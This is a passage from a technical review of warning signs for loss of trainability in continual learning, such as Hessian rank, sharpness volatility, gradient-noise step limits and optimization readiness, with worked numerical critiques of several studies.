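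Suppose two units have incoming weights of 3 and 1 and are otherwise the same. Changing both weights to 2 lowers the sum of squared weights from 10 to 8, so weight decay pulls the units towards each other. Once they are identical, they receive the same gradient and move together, so the network effectively has one fewer unit. The direction that would separate them then has no first-order effect on the output, so its Gauss-Newton curvature is zero. A high ratio of learning rate to batch size can cause a similar collapse through gradient noise.

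Weight decay can therefore help or harm trainability. It stops the weights from growing, which often preserves plasticity, but it also pulls the network towards states with less capacity.

### A network that failed with its rank intact

In September 2025, Baveja and colleagues reported a counterexample. They trained a network with two layers of 256 units on random-label MNIST, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and L2 weight decay of 0.001. Its Hessian rank stayed high, but its accuracy fell to about 0.1, which is chance for ten classes. A second network, trained with a Wasserstein regulariser that keeps the distribution of weights close to the initial one, had similarly stable rank but kept an accuracy of about 0.65. An alarm based on rank would have missed the first network's failure.

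The rank estimate could have missed a partial collapse, because Baveja and colleagues used the gradients of only 100 examples, which caps the estimate at 100. A collapse to a handful of directions would still have been visible, since 100 gradients confined to ten directions have a rank of at most ten.

A stronger reply is that the result may depend on how rank is defined. Baveja and colleagues used Lewandowski and colleagues' 99% rank, which stays the same if every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, unlike Prakash and colleagues' fixed-threshold count. Weight decay shrinks weights, and smaller weights often mean lower curvature throughout the network, so the L2 network may have kept its 99% rank while all its directions became too flat to learn along. This is a guess, because Baveja and colleagues do not report a fixed-threshold count for this network. Computing one would show whether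 the result is evidence against spectral collapse as well as against the 99% rank.

There may also have been nothing wrong with the curvature. Prakash and colleagues' condition is necessary but not sufficient, and their theory assumes exact gradients. A network can have plenty of fast directions and still fail because its steps are too large for the amount of noise in its gradients. Baveja and colleagues favour this explanation. They found that under L2 weight decay the effective step size drifted upwards from task to task and accuracy deteriorated, while the curvature signal remained consistent. In that case the theory of spectral collapse could still be correct, but rank would be an incomplete warning sign because a network with high rank could fail for another reason.

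Their other results suggest that whether the Hessian rank falls depends on the settings. Their scheduler experiments used the same L2 weight decay and a standard learning rate of 0.001, and there the rank did fall under ordinary training. The same kind of network can therefore fail on the same problem with or without a fall in rank. An alarm tuned on runs at one learning rate could miss failures at another, which is a serious weakness in continual learning, where there is usually no chance to retune.

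Baveja and colleagues also suggest when a falling rank should be a useful warning. If the curvature concentrates in fewer directions and the gradient moves into those directions too, the network can keep learning. If the gradient does not, less of each step lies along the curved directions, and noise dominates more of the updates. They measure this with cos²θ, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies within the remaining curved directions. If that share drops from 0.8 to 0.4 while the noise stays the same, the largest useful step size within those directions roughly halves. Prakash and colleagues give a similar condition, that the error must lie along fast directions. Both groups suggest recording where the gradient or the error lies alongside the number of curved directions, since a falling rank is more worrying when that overlap is not rising.

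## Unstable sharpness and gradient noise as warning signs

A network can keep a high Hessian rank and still fail because its steps are too large. To predict this failure, Baveja and colleagues estimate the largest step that should still make progress in each layer, given the gradient noise and the swings in sharpness. They compare this limit with the step that Adam is taking. If a layer's steps often exceed its limit, they expect the network to lose trainability.

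### Single measurements that mislead

Baveja and colleagues first examined six measurements: Hessian rank, sharpness, weight size, gradient size, the ratio of gradient to weights, and unit-sign entropy. Unit-sign entropy measures how evenly a hidden unit's input splits between positive and negative values across examples. None of the six reliably predicted loss of trainability. The runs they compared all used random-label MNIST but differed in learning rate, regulariser or the slope that leaky ReLU applies to negative inputs.

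Sharpness rose together in the networks with slopes of 0.3 and 0.7, although only one of them failed. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), Cohen and colleagues found that with Adam, raw sharpness usually keeps rising even after preconditioned sharpness levels off, because Adam moves into more curved regions and adjusts its rescaling to compensate. An alarm with a fixed threshold on raw sharpness would therefore eventually go off in many healthy runs.

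Weight size is no better as a warning sign. Growing weights can slow learning, but the network that fell to chance accuracy with its rank intact used weight decay, which limits weight growth.

A small gradient may mean that a network is stuck or that it has finished learning the task. The gradient's size also doesn't show whether it is reliable. If the gradients of individual examples point in nearly the same direction, even a small average gradient is a clear signal, but if their directions differ widely, the average may be mostly noise.

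A ReLU unit whose input is positive for every example has a unit-sign entropy of zero and behaves like a linear unit. The linear networks in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments kept learning, so this apparent loss of capacity does not necessarily mean a loss of trainability. High entropy does not guarantee trainability either, because it does not depend on the step size, which can be too large even for a network with varied units.

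### How much noise a step can tolerate

The gradient of a mini-batch is the true gradient g plus noise. Suppose the gradients of single examples scatter around g with a total variance of σ². Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces this variance to σ²/B. If the curvature is at most λ in every direction, a step of size α changes the expected loss by at most

−α|g|² + ½λα²(|g|² + σ²/B)

The negative term is the progress from moving downhill. The positive term is the penalty for curvature, which grows with the squared length of the step, including the part of the step that is noise. The expected loss therefore falls if

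α < (2/λ) × |g|² / (|g|² + σ²/B)

The fraction is the share of the mini-batch gradient's expected squared length that comes from the true gradient. Without noise, it is 1 and the limit is 2/λ, the same stability limit as in the two-weight bowl. If noise reduces the fraction to a tenth, the limit is a tenth as large.

*No More Pesky Learning Rates* (Schaul, Zhang and LeCun, 2012) derives the best step size for a noisy bowl-shaped loss as the same fraction divided by the curvature, which is half the limit. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) predicts the largest useful batch size from the ratio σ²/|g|², called the noise scale, which is the number of examples at which noise and signal are equally large. Wang and colleagues use the fraction itself in their indicator and call it "gradient reliability", but they do not test sharpness volatility.

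Baveja and colleagues simplify the limit. They assume that noise is much larger than signal, so the fraction becomes B|g|²/σ², and they leave out the constant 2/λ. The result is

noise limit = B|g|² / σ²

For example, with a batch of 256, a squared gradient length of 0.01 and a per-example variance of 2, the noise scale is 200 examples and the noise limit is 1.28, but the exact fraction is 0.56. The simplified formula is accurate only when its result is far below 1, because the exact fraction cannot exceed 1.

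The noise limit is proportional to the square of the gradient, so if the gradient halves while the noise stays the same, the limit drops from 1.28 to 0.32. A shrinking gradient is therefore more worrying when the noise does not shrink with it.

### Adjusted sharpness and its volatility

The noise limit assumes that curvature stays constant. In a real run, curvature changes from step to step, and a step size that is safe on average can be too large when sharpness peaks. Baveja and colleagues add a limit to account for this variation.

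They start from adjusted sharpness, which approximates the learning rate times Adam's preconditioned sharpness. Instead of applying Adam's separate divisor for each weight, they use one typical divisor, the root mean square:

adjusted sharpness = sharpness × learning rate / typical divisor

With plain gradient descent, they use the raw sharpness. Sharpness volatility is the variance of adjusted sharpness over recent steps, divided by its mean. If the readings alternate between 10 and 30, the mean is 20, the variance is 100 and the volatility is 5. If they alternate between 19 and 21, the mean is the same but the volatility is 0.05. The corresponding limit is

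volatility limit = 1 / (κ × volatility)

where κ is a constant that stands in for several unknown factors. Because its value is a choice, the volatility limit can show whether conditions are getting better or worse, but it does not give an absolute safe step size.

### The combined limit

The combined limit treats volatility as extra gradient noise:

combined limit = B|g|² / (σ² + volatility × |g|²)

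Baveja and colleagues calculate this limit for each layer from its own gradient, noise and sharpness, and compare it with the layer's effective step size. In the example above, a volatility of 9 lowers the limit only from 1.28 to 1.22, while a volatility of 200 halves it.

The table extends the example to a cleaner and a noisier gradient, keeping the batch size at 256 and the variance at 2.

| Volatility | Squared gradient 0.2 (noise scale 10) | Squared gradient 0.01 (noise scale 200) | Squared gradient 0.001 (noise scale 2,000) |
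|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.6 | 1.28 | 0.128 |
| 9 | 13.5 | 1.22 | 0.127 |
| 200 | 1.22 | 0.64 | 0.116 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.085 |

Volatility halves the limit when it equals the noise scale and has little effect when it is much smaller. An alarm based on the combined limit therefore responds to unstable sharpness only if the gradient has fairly little noise or the sharpness swings are very large. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale increases as the loss falls. If that also happens within each task, volatility should affect the limit most early in a task.

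A volatility of 200 is also hard to reach in ordinary training. According to *Taming Curvature* (2026), the learning rate times preconditioned sharpness settles at 38 for Adam with its usual momentum. If adjusted sharpness averaged 38 with a standard deviation of 18.5, about half the mean, the volatility would be 9. A volatility of 200 would need a standard deviation of 87, more than twice the mean. So in many runs the combined limit will be almost the same as the noise limit.

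### Why the effective step size drifts upwards

Adam's effective step size for a weight is the learning rate divided by the square root of the weight's average squared gradient. Baveja and colleagues average this step size over all the weights in a layer. When gradients shrink, the effective step size rises even if the learning rate stays the same.

The network's first layer connects 784 pixels to 256 units and has 200,960 weights, including biases. Suppose the gradient in the example belongs to this layer and is spread evenly over its weights. The mini-batch gradient has an expected squared length of 0.0178, so the divisor for each weight is about 0.0003. At a learning rate of 0.001, the effective step size is 3.4, above the noise limit of 1.28.

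If the gradient and its noise both shrank tenfold, the effective step size would rise to 34 while the noise limit stayed at 1.28. If only the true gradient shrank tenfold, the noise limit would fall to 0.0128 and the effective step size would rise to about 5. Steps can therefore become too large by this measure with no change in curvature, as happened in the network trained with L2 weight decay.

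Two other groups describe the opposite problem. Kastner and colleagues list a falling effective learning rate among the causes of plasticity loss, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* proposes raising it again during training. Both calculate the effective learning rate by dividing the learning rate by the size of the weights. If scaling up all of a network's weights together doesn't change its output, the same update has less effect when the weights are larger.

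These accounts rely on different measurements and can both be true of the same network. If the gradients shrink tenfold and the weights double in size, Baveja and colleagues' effective step size rises tenfold while the learning rate relative to the weights halves. The distance each weight moves hardly changes, because Adam multiplies the larger effective step size by a smaller gradient. But the accounts imply opposite remedies, one lowering the learning rate and the other raising it. Briefly training one copy of the network at a higher rate and another at a lower rate would show which remedy fits.

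### What the runs showed

Baveja and colleagues tested the limits on their stream of 40 random-label MNIST tasks, using the same two-layer network as in their rank comparison. With batches of 256, each task took about 20,500 updates. They used Adam with a default learning rate of 0.001, logged measurements every 40 updates and averaged the results over three random seeds.

They plotted the first layer's effective step size against the noise, volatility and combined limits during task 1, during task 10 and over the first ten tasks. The plots cover L2 weight decay, the Wasserstein regulariser and concatenated ReLU, an activation function that outputs the positive and negative parts of its input separately. They report that volatility rises and the volatility limit shrinks before accuracy collapses. The first layer, which holds about three-quarters of the network's weights, drives the signal.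 Under their rule, one layer exceeding its limit counts as a violation.

This is evidence that unstable sharpness can come before the failure. However, Baveja and colleagues don't report a lead time or a false-alarm rate, and they set no threshold for when a rise in volatility counts as a warning. Averaging over seeds can also change the apparent order of events. Suppose accuracy falls at task 12 in all three runs, while volatility rises at task 4 in one run and at task 13 in the other two. The average volatility starts to rise eight tasks before the failure, even though volatility rose after the failure in two of the three runs.

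The curvature signal stayed steady in the L2 network, so an alarm based on sharpness volatility alone would probably have missed the network's failure. An alarm based on Hessian rank would have missed it too.

### A prediction scaled to fit the outcome

The paper's most direct test of prediction compares the network's actual trainability with the share of steps at which at least one layer's effective step size exceeds its combined limit. Baveja and colleagues explain that this share captures only relative behaviour, so they scale it to fit the range of the actual trainability curve.

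After this scaling, the size of the predicted change carries no information. For example, suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% to 10% over three stages of training. A share of violations that rises from 40% to 42% to 44% would match this decline perfectly after flipping and stretching, and so would one that rises from 10% to 50% to 90%. The second would be a useful warning, but the first could easily be an accident. Any quantity that moves steadily in one direction, even the task number, would also fit a steady decline.

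Scaling also breaks the rule that a warning may use only information available when it is issued, because the range of the accuracy curve is known only after accuracy has fallen. The curves therefore show only that violations and failure change together.

### Problems in the derivation

Leaving the factor 2/λ out of the noise limit would be harmless if the sharpness λ stayed the same, but it changes during training. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.1, for example, leaves Adam's training almost unchanged, because each gradient and its divisor both shrink tenfold. But the effective step size grows tenfold, while the noise limit and the volatility stay the same. A layer whose limit is 1.28 could go from an effective step size of 0.5 to one of 5, and so appear to be in danger although its training has barely changed. With the factor included, the limit would also rise tenfold, because sharpness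 falls tenfold. Wang and colleagues keep the factor because their guarantee of progress requires a step size below the gradient reliability divided by the largest curvature.

Noise adds σ²/B to the expected squared length of a mini-batch gradient, so using that gradient to compute the noise limit makes the limit too high by 1 on average. If the measured squared length in the example is 0.01, noise probably accounts for about 0.008 of it, and the limit should be 0.28 instead of 1.28. A network whose true gradient is zero would still have an estimated limit of about 1, so an effective step size of 0.5 would look safe.

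**The effect of variance.** In the bowl, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom along the steepest direction by 1 − αλ. Baveja and colleagues let λ vary from step to step, with mean μ and variance s², and take the average logarithm of this factor. They show that it is at most

−αμ − ½α²(μ² + s²)

A negative average means the distance shrinks over time. The derivation then requires the second term to stay below a fraction c of the first in magnitude, which gives α ≤ 2cμ / (μ² + s²). But both terms are negative, so more variance lowers the bound on the average and makes the guaranteed shrinkage faster. For example, if αλ is 0.5 at two successive steps, 25% of the distance remains, but if it is 0.2 and then 0.8, with the same average, only 16% remains. The bound also assumes αλ stays below 1, which rules out the overshooting the limit is supposed to prevent.

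The same formula follows from requiring the average squared distance to shrink. If the swings in sharpness are independent from step to step, this means 1 − 2αμ + α²(μ² + s²) < 1, or α < 2μ / (μ² + s²), which is their condition with c = 1. Variance does lower this limit, because averaging the squares gives more weight to the rare steps that overshoot.

Baveja and colleagues get a limit that depends only on volatility by assuming that the variance of sharpness is much larger than its squared mean. When sharpness hovers around a stability limit, its variance is usually too small for this assumption to hold. For example, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 90, the volatility is 9 and the full formula gives a limit of 0.105, but the simplified formula gives 2/9, or about 0.22. That is higher than the limit of 0.2 for a constant sharpness of 10, so the simplification makes unstable sharpness look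 safer than stable sharpness in this case.

The paper's other derivation is sound on this point. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity with a known mean and variance can rise far above its mean. In the same example, the step size must be at most 0.052 to ensure that no more than 10% of steps are unstable. More variance lowers this limit, as it should, but Baveja and colleagues use the limit only as an optional extra cap.

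Adjusted sharpness already includes Adam's step size, but the derivation multiplies it by the step size again. For example, the bowl diverged with a sharpness of 10 and a step size of 0.25, whose product is 2.5, above the stability limit of 2. Multiplying by 0.25 again gives 0.625, which looks safe. With a step size above 1, the same mistake would make the test too strict. The error doesn't arise with plain gradient descent, where the formula uses raw sharpness, but all the published runs use Adam.

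Ignoring momentum is another source of error. According to *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), the limit of 2 divided by the learning rate applies only without momentum. Adam's usual momentum raises the limit 19-fold, so using the lower limit would classify many stable steps as unstable.

With κ = 1, a volatility of 9 would by itself give a limit of 0.11, far below the noise limit of 1.28. It barely affects the combined limit, though, because the combined formula in effect divides volatility by the batch size. Dividing by the batch size makes sense for gradient noise, which averages out over more examples. But the swings in sharpness are already measured from step to step, and a larger batch does not average them out again.

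Volatility, the variance of the sharpness readings divided by their mean, grows in proportion to the readings. Readings with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 have a volatility of 1. If every reading becomes ten times larger, the volatility rises to 10, although the relative swings are the same. Volatility can therefore rise because a healthy network is getting sharper, which makes it partly a measure of sharpness level, one of the indicators that Baveja and colleagues rejected. It can also fall when all the eigenvalues shrink, so a spectral collapse that included the largest eigenvalue could make the network look safer. Dividing the variance by the squared mean would remove this dependence on scale.

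### Differences between the text and the appendix

The paper describes some of its measurements inconsistently, and the differences are large enough to affect an alarm. For example, the main text describes updating the sharpness estimate with one Hessian-vector product per training step, while the appendix describes power iteration with about 100 steps. An estimate that has not converged fluctuates even when the true sharpness is constant, and the measured volatility would include those fluctuations.

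The definition of volatility uses the variance over a recent window. The implementation notes describe a queue of 30 readings, but use the squared difference between the latest reading and the running mean. Suppose 29 readings are 10 and one is 40. The mean is 11 and the variance is 29, so dividing the variance by the mean gives a volatility of 2.6. With the squared difference, volatility is 76 at the spike and 0.09 at every other reading. In this example, an alarm with a threshold of 5 would fire once with the squared difference and not at all with the variance.

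A revised version of the paper gives the newest reading a weight of 0.9 in the running mean. If sharpness jumped from 10 to 40, the mean would move to 37, and the squared difference between the new reading and the mean would be 9, compared with 900 from the old mean. Weights of 0.9 for the old mean and 0.1 for the new reading are more usual, so this may be a misprint.

The effective step size also has two definitions. For the comparison with the limits, Baveja and colleagues average the effective step sizes of all the weights. For adjusted sharpness, they divide the learning rate by the root mean square of the divisors. With a learning rate of 0.001 and two weights whose divisors are 0.001 and 0.1, the first definition gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.014. A few weights with tiny gradients can dominate the average, so it may rise because some units have become inactive, even if the rest of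 the layer is training normally.

### Sharpness also fluctuates in healthy runs

Sharpness also oscillates at the edge of stability in healthy training, so an alarm needs a baseline for the network's normal volatility. That baseline may change with the learning rate and batch size.

Mini-batches make the baseline harder to set. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the sharpness measured on all the data settles below the usual limit, and that smaller batches lower it further. It credits Andreyev and Beneventano with finding that the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's own gradient settles at the limit instead. Sharpness measured on all the data may therefore suggest stability when individual steps are close to unstable. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that the loss can oscillate in mini-batch training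 for reasons other than instability.

Task boundaries are another source of false alarms, because the Hessian and Adam's divisors both change there. If readings are 40 updates apart, a window of 30 covers 1,200 updates, so it mixes readings from two loss surfaces for the first 6% of each task. Volatility would tend to rise at all 39 boundaries in a stream of 40 tasks, even in a network that learns every task. Clearing the window at known boundaries would solve this, but the alarm would then lack a full window at the start of each task, when a warning would be most useful.

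### The pattern without the derivation

The errors in the derivation do not invalidate the observations. In one small network trained on random-label MNIST with Adam and batches of 256, layers exceeded their estimated limits more often as trainability fell, and volatility rose before accuracy collapsed. A step-size scheduler based on the limits also improved accuracy in this setting, although lower learning rates might have helped for reasons unrelated to the formula.

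Changing the batch size would directly test the noise explanation, because the noise limit is proportional to batch size. A batch of 1,024 should have four times the limit of a batch of 256 and so delay the failure, if the gradient, the noise and the effective step size stay about the same. The settings Baveja and colleagues list include only batches of 256.

It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from curvature. Sharpness volatility has little effect on the combined limit at the values expected in ordinary training, and the L2 network failed while its curvature signal was steady. The useful signals may be the gradient noise and the effective step size, which need only first derivatives and the averages Adam already stores. Running the same alarm with volatility set to zero would show whether measuring sharpness adds any warning.

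## Testing whether a warning sign predicts future learning

Most of the evidence for Hessian rank and sharpness volatility consists of curves that move together in a few runs. A proper test treats each warning sign as a forecast and compares it with what the network later learns. The experimenter has to:

1. choose the outcome, such as the fraction of the loss that the next 100 steps remove;
2. compute the indicator only from information available before the outcome;
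3. score it on runs that played no part in choosing its settings;
4. remove any trend over time that the indicator and the outcome share;
5. compare it with indicators that take much less computation, such as the size of the gradient.

### Choosing what to predict

Every run records accuracy on each new task, so it is a convenient outcome to predict, but it is comparable only across equally difficult tasks. A fixed probe task, such as the Vietnamese text Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used, provides the same test at every point in a run.

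The probe task can still favour some networks. Lyle and colleagues made their targets by passing each input through a newly initialised network, multiplying the output by 100,000 and taking the sine, which gives values with no pattern to exploit. They added the trained network's average prediction to every target. Without this offset, a fresh network would have started nearer to the targets than the trained one, because its outputs are close to zero.

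Wang and colleagues trained their networks with Adam but measured the k-step gain with plain stochastic gradient descent. A network with tiny gradients may barely change under plain gradient descent but still learn normally under Adam. An indicator that predicts this gain well may therefore be worse at predicting learning in the rest of the Adam run.

### The 2023 falsification design

Lyle and colleagues designed an early test that could rule out explanations of plasticity loss. They reasoned that if a quantity causes plasticity loss, its correlation with plasticity should keep the same sign when the task, the images or the optimiser changes. They trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents on artificial problems built from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Every 5,000 steps they paused training and measured plasticity on ten random target functions.

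One study examined the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features and the share of inactive units. Each correlated positively with plasticity in some problems and negatively in others. For example, larger weights were associated with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 but slightly less on MNIST. For feature rank and inactive units, the sign of the correlation depended on how the problem rewarded the agent. Most of the correlations were weak, and in many problems there was no correlation.

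This reversal is a serious problem for an alarm, because a limit on weight size set using the CIFAR-10 runs would tend to flag the healthier networks on MNIST. However, the test concerns causes, and a symptom that causes nothing can still be a useful warning within one setting. Lyle and colleagues did not apply this test to curvature. They supported the case for curvature with other evidence, such as learning curves that became slower and more erratic in later copies of a network.

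The timing of a symptom can also differ between models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted "lazy" attention heads, which spread their attention almost evenly over the text instead of picking out relevant words. These heads became more common before learning deteriorated in the 106-million-weight model but only afterwards in the 12-million-weight model, so an alarm based on them would have given advance warning only in the larger model.

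### High rank without learning

Wang and colleagues proved that two indicators, the rank of the features and the rank of the tangent kernel, can fail completely. The tangent kernel is essentially the matrix G from the theory of spectral collapse.

Their regression problem has 100 training examples and a network with one hidden layer. The output weights are all zero, so the network outputs zero for everything. Each of the first 98 examples activates its own hidden unit, and the last two activate none. The target is 1 for one of these two, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The network is already right on the first 98 examples and cannot learn the other two, because inactive units pass back no gradient. The features and the tangent kernel both have rank 98 out of a possible 100, yet the k-step gain is zero for every k and every learning rate. A wide enough network with random hidden weights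 would very probably remove almost all the loss in one step.

In the classification example, half the examples belong to each class, and every hidden unit responds with the same total strength to both classes. Raising a unit's output weight therefore helps one class exactly as much as it hurts the other. The gradient over all the data is zero, although the feature rank is again 98. Single examples still have nonzero gradients, so training on mini-batches could move the weights.

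In both cases, the features vary in many directions but not in the one the labels require. Wang and colleagues call the constructions deliberately artificial and do not expect ordinary training to produce such networks. The examples prove that high rank does not guarantee learning, but they do not show that rank is usually misleading.

The proofs do not cover Hessian rank, and whether it would detect the problem depends on how it is estimated. In the regression example, the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian has rank 98, the same as the tangent kernel, so an alarm based on it would not go off. Lewandowski and colleagues' estimate uses the gradients of single examples, which are all zero in that network, so it would give a rank of zero and correctly identify the problem.

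### Optimization readiness

Wang and colleagues propose an indicator based on the gradient instead. If g is the gradient over the whole task and V is the variance of the mini-batch gradient around it, then

optimization readiness = (|g|² / loss) × |g|² / (|g|² + V)

The first factor, which they call gradient strength, is high when the loss is steep relative to its current value. The second factor is the gradient reliability described earlier, the share of the mini-batch gradient's expected squared length that is signal.

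They prove that readiness guarantees a minimum gain from one step of mini-batch gradient descent. Suppose the curvature is at most λ in every direction and the learning rate η is below reliability / λ. Then

one-step gain ≥ a(1 − a) / λ × optimization readiness, where a = ηλ / reliability

In the earlier example with a noise scale of 200 examples, the squared gradient length is 0.01 and the reliability is 0.56. If the loss is 0.5, the strength is 0.02 and the readiness is 0.011. With λ = 10, the learning rate must be below 0.056. At half that rate, a is 0.5 and the step is guaranteed to remove at least 0.03% of the loss on average.

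The guarantee covers a single step. It also depends on curvature, whereas readiness does not. Two networks with the same readiness but curvature limits of 10 and 100 have best guaranteed gains that differ tenfold. Measuring sharpness as well might therefore improve the forecast, but Wang and colleagues do not report a combined indicator.

### Ranking saved networks

Wang and colleagues tested the indicators on networks trained on 20 task sequences from each of two benchmarks, Slowly-Changing Regression and Permuted MNIST. They saved a copy of the network every five tasks, which gave 201 copies per run on the regression problem and 161 on Permuted MNIST. They measured each copy's k-step gain and its indicators on separate validation tasks. An indicator's score is the fraction of pairs of copies that it ranks in the same order as their gains, so guessing would score 0.5.

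| Benchmark | Indicator | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly-Changing Regression | Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| | Tangent-kernel rank | 0.765 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| | Hessian rank | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| | Feature rank (entropy) | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.704 |
| | Share of active units | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.679 |
| Permuted MNIST | Optimization readiness | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.899 |
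| | Feature rank (entropy) | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| | Hessian rank | 0.821 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
| | Share of active units | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.391 |

Hessian rank predicts better than chance in every column, but on Permuted MNIST its score falls from 0.821 to 0.717 as the forecast gets longer, while readiness stays near 0.90. Feature rank, which takes much less computation, also beats Hessian rank there. Hessian rank may do worse on Permuted MNIST partly because Wang and colleagues had to approximate it from per-example gradients.

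The share of active units ranks most Permuted MNIST pairs backwards. Flipping its sign would raise its score there to about 0.65 but lower its score on the regression problem to about 0.33. Lyle and colleagues found the same kind of reversal.

The one-step scores are weaker evidence than they appear. For a small step, the one-step gain is approximately the learning rate times the gradient strength, so readiness is nearly the same quantity as the outcome it is meant to predict. The 100-step scores are a better test, but 100 steps cover only a tenth of a task in Slowly-Changing Regression and a hundredth of one in Permuted MNIST, so they give little evidence about whether the network will still be learning at the end of the task.

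Wang and colleagues also took the networks trained on scrambled digits and measured their one-step gain on scrambled images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Readiness scored 0.971, the squared size of the gradient 0.965, entropy-based feature rank 0.889, and Hessian rank 0.852. The squared gradient size, the simplest gradient measurement, therefore did almost as well as readiness and much better than Hessian rank, the curvature measure. Anyone who proposes a curvature alarm should report how it compares with the gradient's size on the same data.

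### The need for labels

Readiness uses the new task's labels, so it cannot give a warning before that task starts. But it may need only a few labels, and these arrive with the first training data. On Slowly-Changing Regression, readiness remained the best indicator when Wang and colleagues estimated it from ten examples. On Permuted MNIST, its accuracy fell with smaller samples, sometimes below that of a feature rank computed from all 10,000 validation examples. It still beat the other indicators when all of them used the same amount of data.

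An experimenter could get notice before a task starts by computing the warning sign on a stand-in task with known labels. Wang and colleagues always computed it on the same task whose gain they were predicting, so their scores do not measure how well a stand-in would work.

Using labels does not by itself make an indicator accurate. On Permuted MNIST, the Hessian rank estimate did worse than feature rank, even though the estimate is computed from per-example gradients, which use labels, and feature rank uses none.

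### The age of the network as a rival indicator

Two copies from one run differ in age as well as in trainability. Suppose the gain rises over the first 10 of 161 saved copies and then falls steadily over the other 151. A rule that always picked the earlier copy as the one with the larger gain would be right for every pair among those 151, which is 11,325 of the 12,880 possible pairs, or 88%. That is higher than every score for Hessian rank on Permuted MNIST. Real gains fluctuate, so the rule would probably do worse than this. Wang and colleagues do not report its score, so it is unclear whether Hessian rank predicted anything that the task number would not have.

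Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, addresses this problem directly. The paper proposes a label-agnostic indicator that measures how many different labellings a network could begin to fit with one very small step. Cheng cannot compute this quantity exactly and estimates a lower bound on it:

1. Generate images of random rectangles and circles on a coloured background.
2. Let the network assign class probabilities to each image, and draw a label at random from those probabilities.
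3. Compute the gradient of the loss on these labels, without updating the weights.
4. Average the squared length of the gradient.

If labels are drawn from a network's own predictions, a network that gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99 will almost always draw that class, so its gradients will be small on average. Drawing labels this way makes the average squared gradient proportional to the sum of the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues, because the squared prediction errors average out to the curvature of the loss. Cheng's estimate therefore measures total curvature on artificial images, but it does not count curved directions, and a few large eigenvalues could dominate it.

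### Removing the trend

Cheng trained an image network of 5.5 million weights on 3,000 Continual ImageNet tasks and computed the indicators at every task boundary to test whether they predicted average test accuracy on the next ten tasks. Accuracy declines over the run, so anything else that changes steadily, even the task number, will correlate with it. Cheng therefore fitted accuracy to the task number and correlated each indicator with the residuals.

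| Indicator | Correlation with the remaining variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Local redundancy | 0.089 |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | 0.073 |
| Size of the weights | 0.046 |
| Share of inactive units | 0.034 |
| Size of the gradient on real task data | 0.016 |

The best correlation, 0.089, explains 0.8% of the remaining variance. Cheng calls it meaningful, and it is the highest of the five, but an alarm based on it would be barely better than one based on the task number alone. Successive outcomes also share nine of their ten tasks, so the reported uncertainty of 0.004 may be too small unless the calculation allowed for the overlap.

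Random differences in task difficulty limit how strongly any warning sign can correlate with later accuracy. Animals are easy to tell from vehicles, for example, while two similar breeds of dog are hard to tell apart. Suppose that difficulty makes accuracy vary by 6 percentage points from task to task (one standard deviation), and that real changes in plasticity around the trend make it vary by 0.5 points. Averaging over ten tasks reduces the variation from difficulty to 1.9 points. Even a perfect measure of plasticity would then have a correlation of only about 0.25 with the outcome. A probe task of constant difficulty would remove most of this noise.

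Removing the trend can also discard real signal. If curvature collapses gradually in every run and causes the decline in accuracy, most of the evidence is in the trend. A fairer test would compare runs that later fail with runs that do not, at the same task number. An indicator that separates the two groups must contain information beyond the network's age.

Cheng did not include Hessian rank or sharpness, so these results do not show how well either would predict future learning after trend removal. The gradient's low score may not contradict Wang and colleagues' results, because the two tests measured different things. Cheng's outcome was accuracy on unseen images from ten other tasks, and the gradient probably came from the task the network had just finished, where the loss is low.

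In a separate experiment, Cheng compared ways of choosing which saved copy of a forecasting network to train further on new data. Across 120 pretraining runs, choosing the copy with the highest local redundancy gave a final validation loss of 0.1937, against 0.1952 for choosing the copy with the lowest pretraining validation loss. The best method, at 0.1918, was to briefly train only each copy's output layer on labelled data from the new task. This again favours measuring learning directly when labels are available.

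### Checking the probe itself

Hofmann and Mäder measured future learning by training a copy of the network for 100 updates on a new task and averaging the drop in loss over those updates. This short probe could itself serve as an alarm, but only if repeated measurements agreed.

Hofmann and Mäder used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. Each network trained on 12 tasks of 100 updates and then for 400 updates on a final task that all the networks shared. They took probe measurements at four points during the final task. The probe tasks were similar to the final task, nearly opposite to it, or unrelated to any earlier task.

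To check repeatability, the researchers ran the same probe twice with different random batches and calculated the share of variance in the results that came from real differences between networks. That share was 0.996 for similar tasks and 0.964 for unrelated ones, but 0.781 for nearly opposite ones, below the 0.80 they had required in advance. Averaging three repeats raised the figure for nearly opposite tasks to 0.940. A single short probe may therefore be too noisy when a new task contradicts an old one, as happens in random-label problems.

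They also tested whether the probe would respond to a known change. They applied the rescaling described earlier, which changes a network's curvature but not its outputs, to a quarter of the hidden units. Halving the incoming weights shifted the probe measurements by 0.205 standard deviations more than random variation did, below their threshold of 0.25. They then planned a second round with stronger changes and 12 training histories instead of six. Dividing the incoming weights by 2, 4 and 8 produced shifts of 0.208, 0.684 and 1.447.

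This result supports the general idea behind curvature indicators, because networks that computed the same function later learned differently. The rescaling also changed the gradients, so the result does not show that curvature caused the difference.

The probe detected past changes less well. Hofmann and Mäder reinitialised the 25 least active units in each hidden layer every 400 updates. The probe clearly distinguished these networks from untouched ones immediately after a reinitialisation, but not 100 or 200 updates later. Either the change had stopped affecting learning by then or the probe was not sensitive enough to detect the remaining effect.

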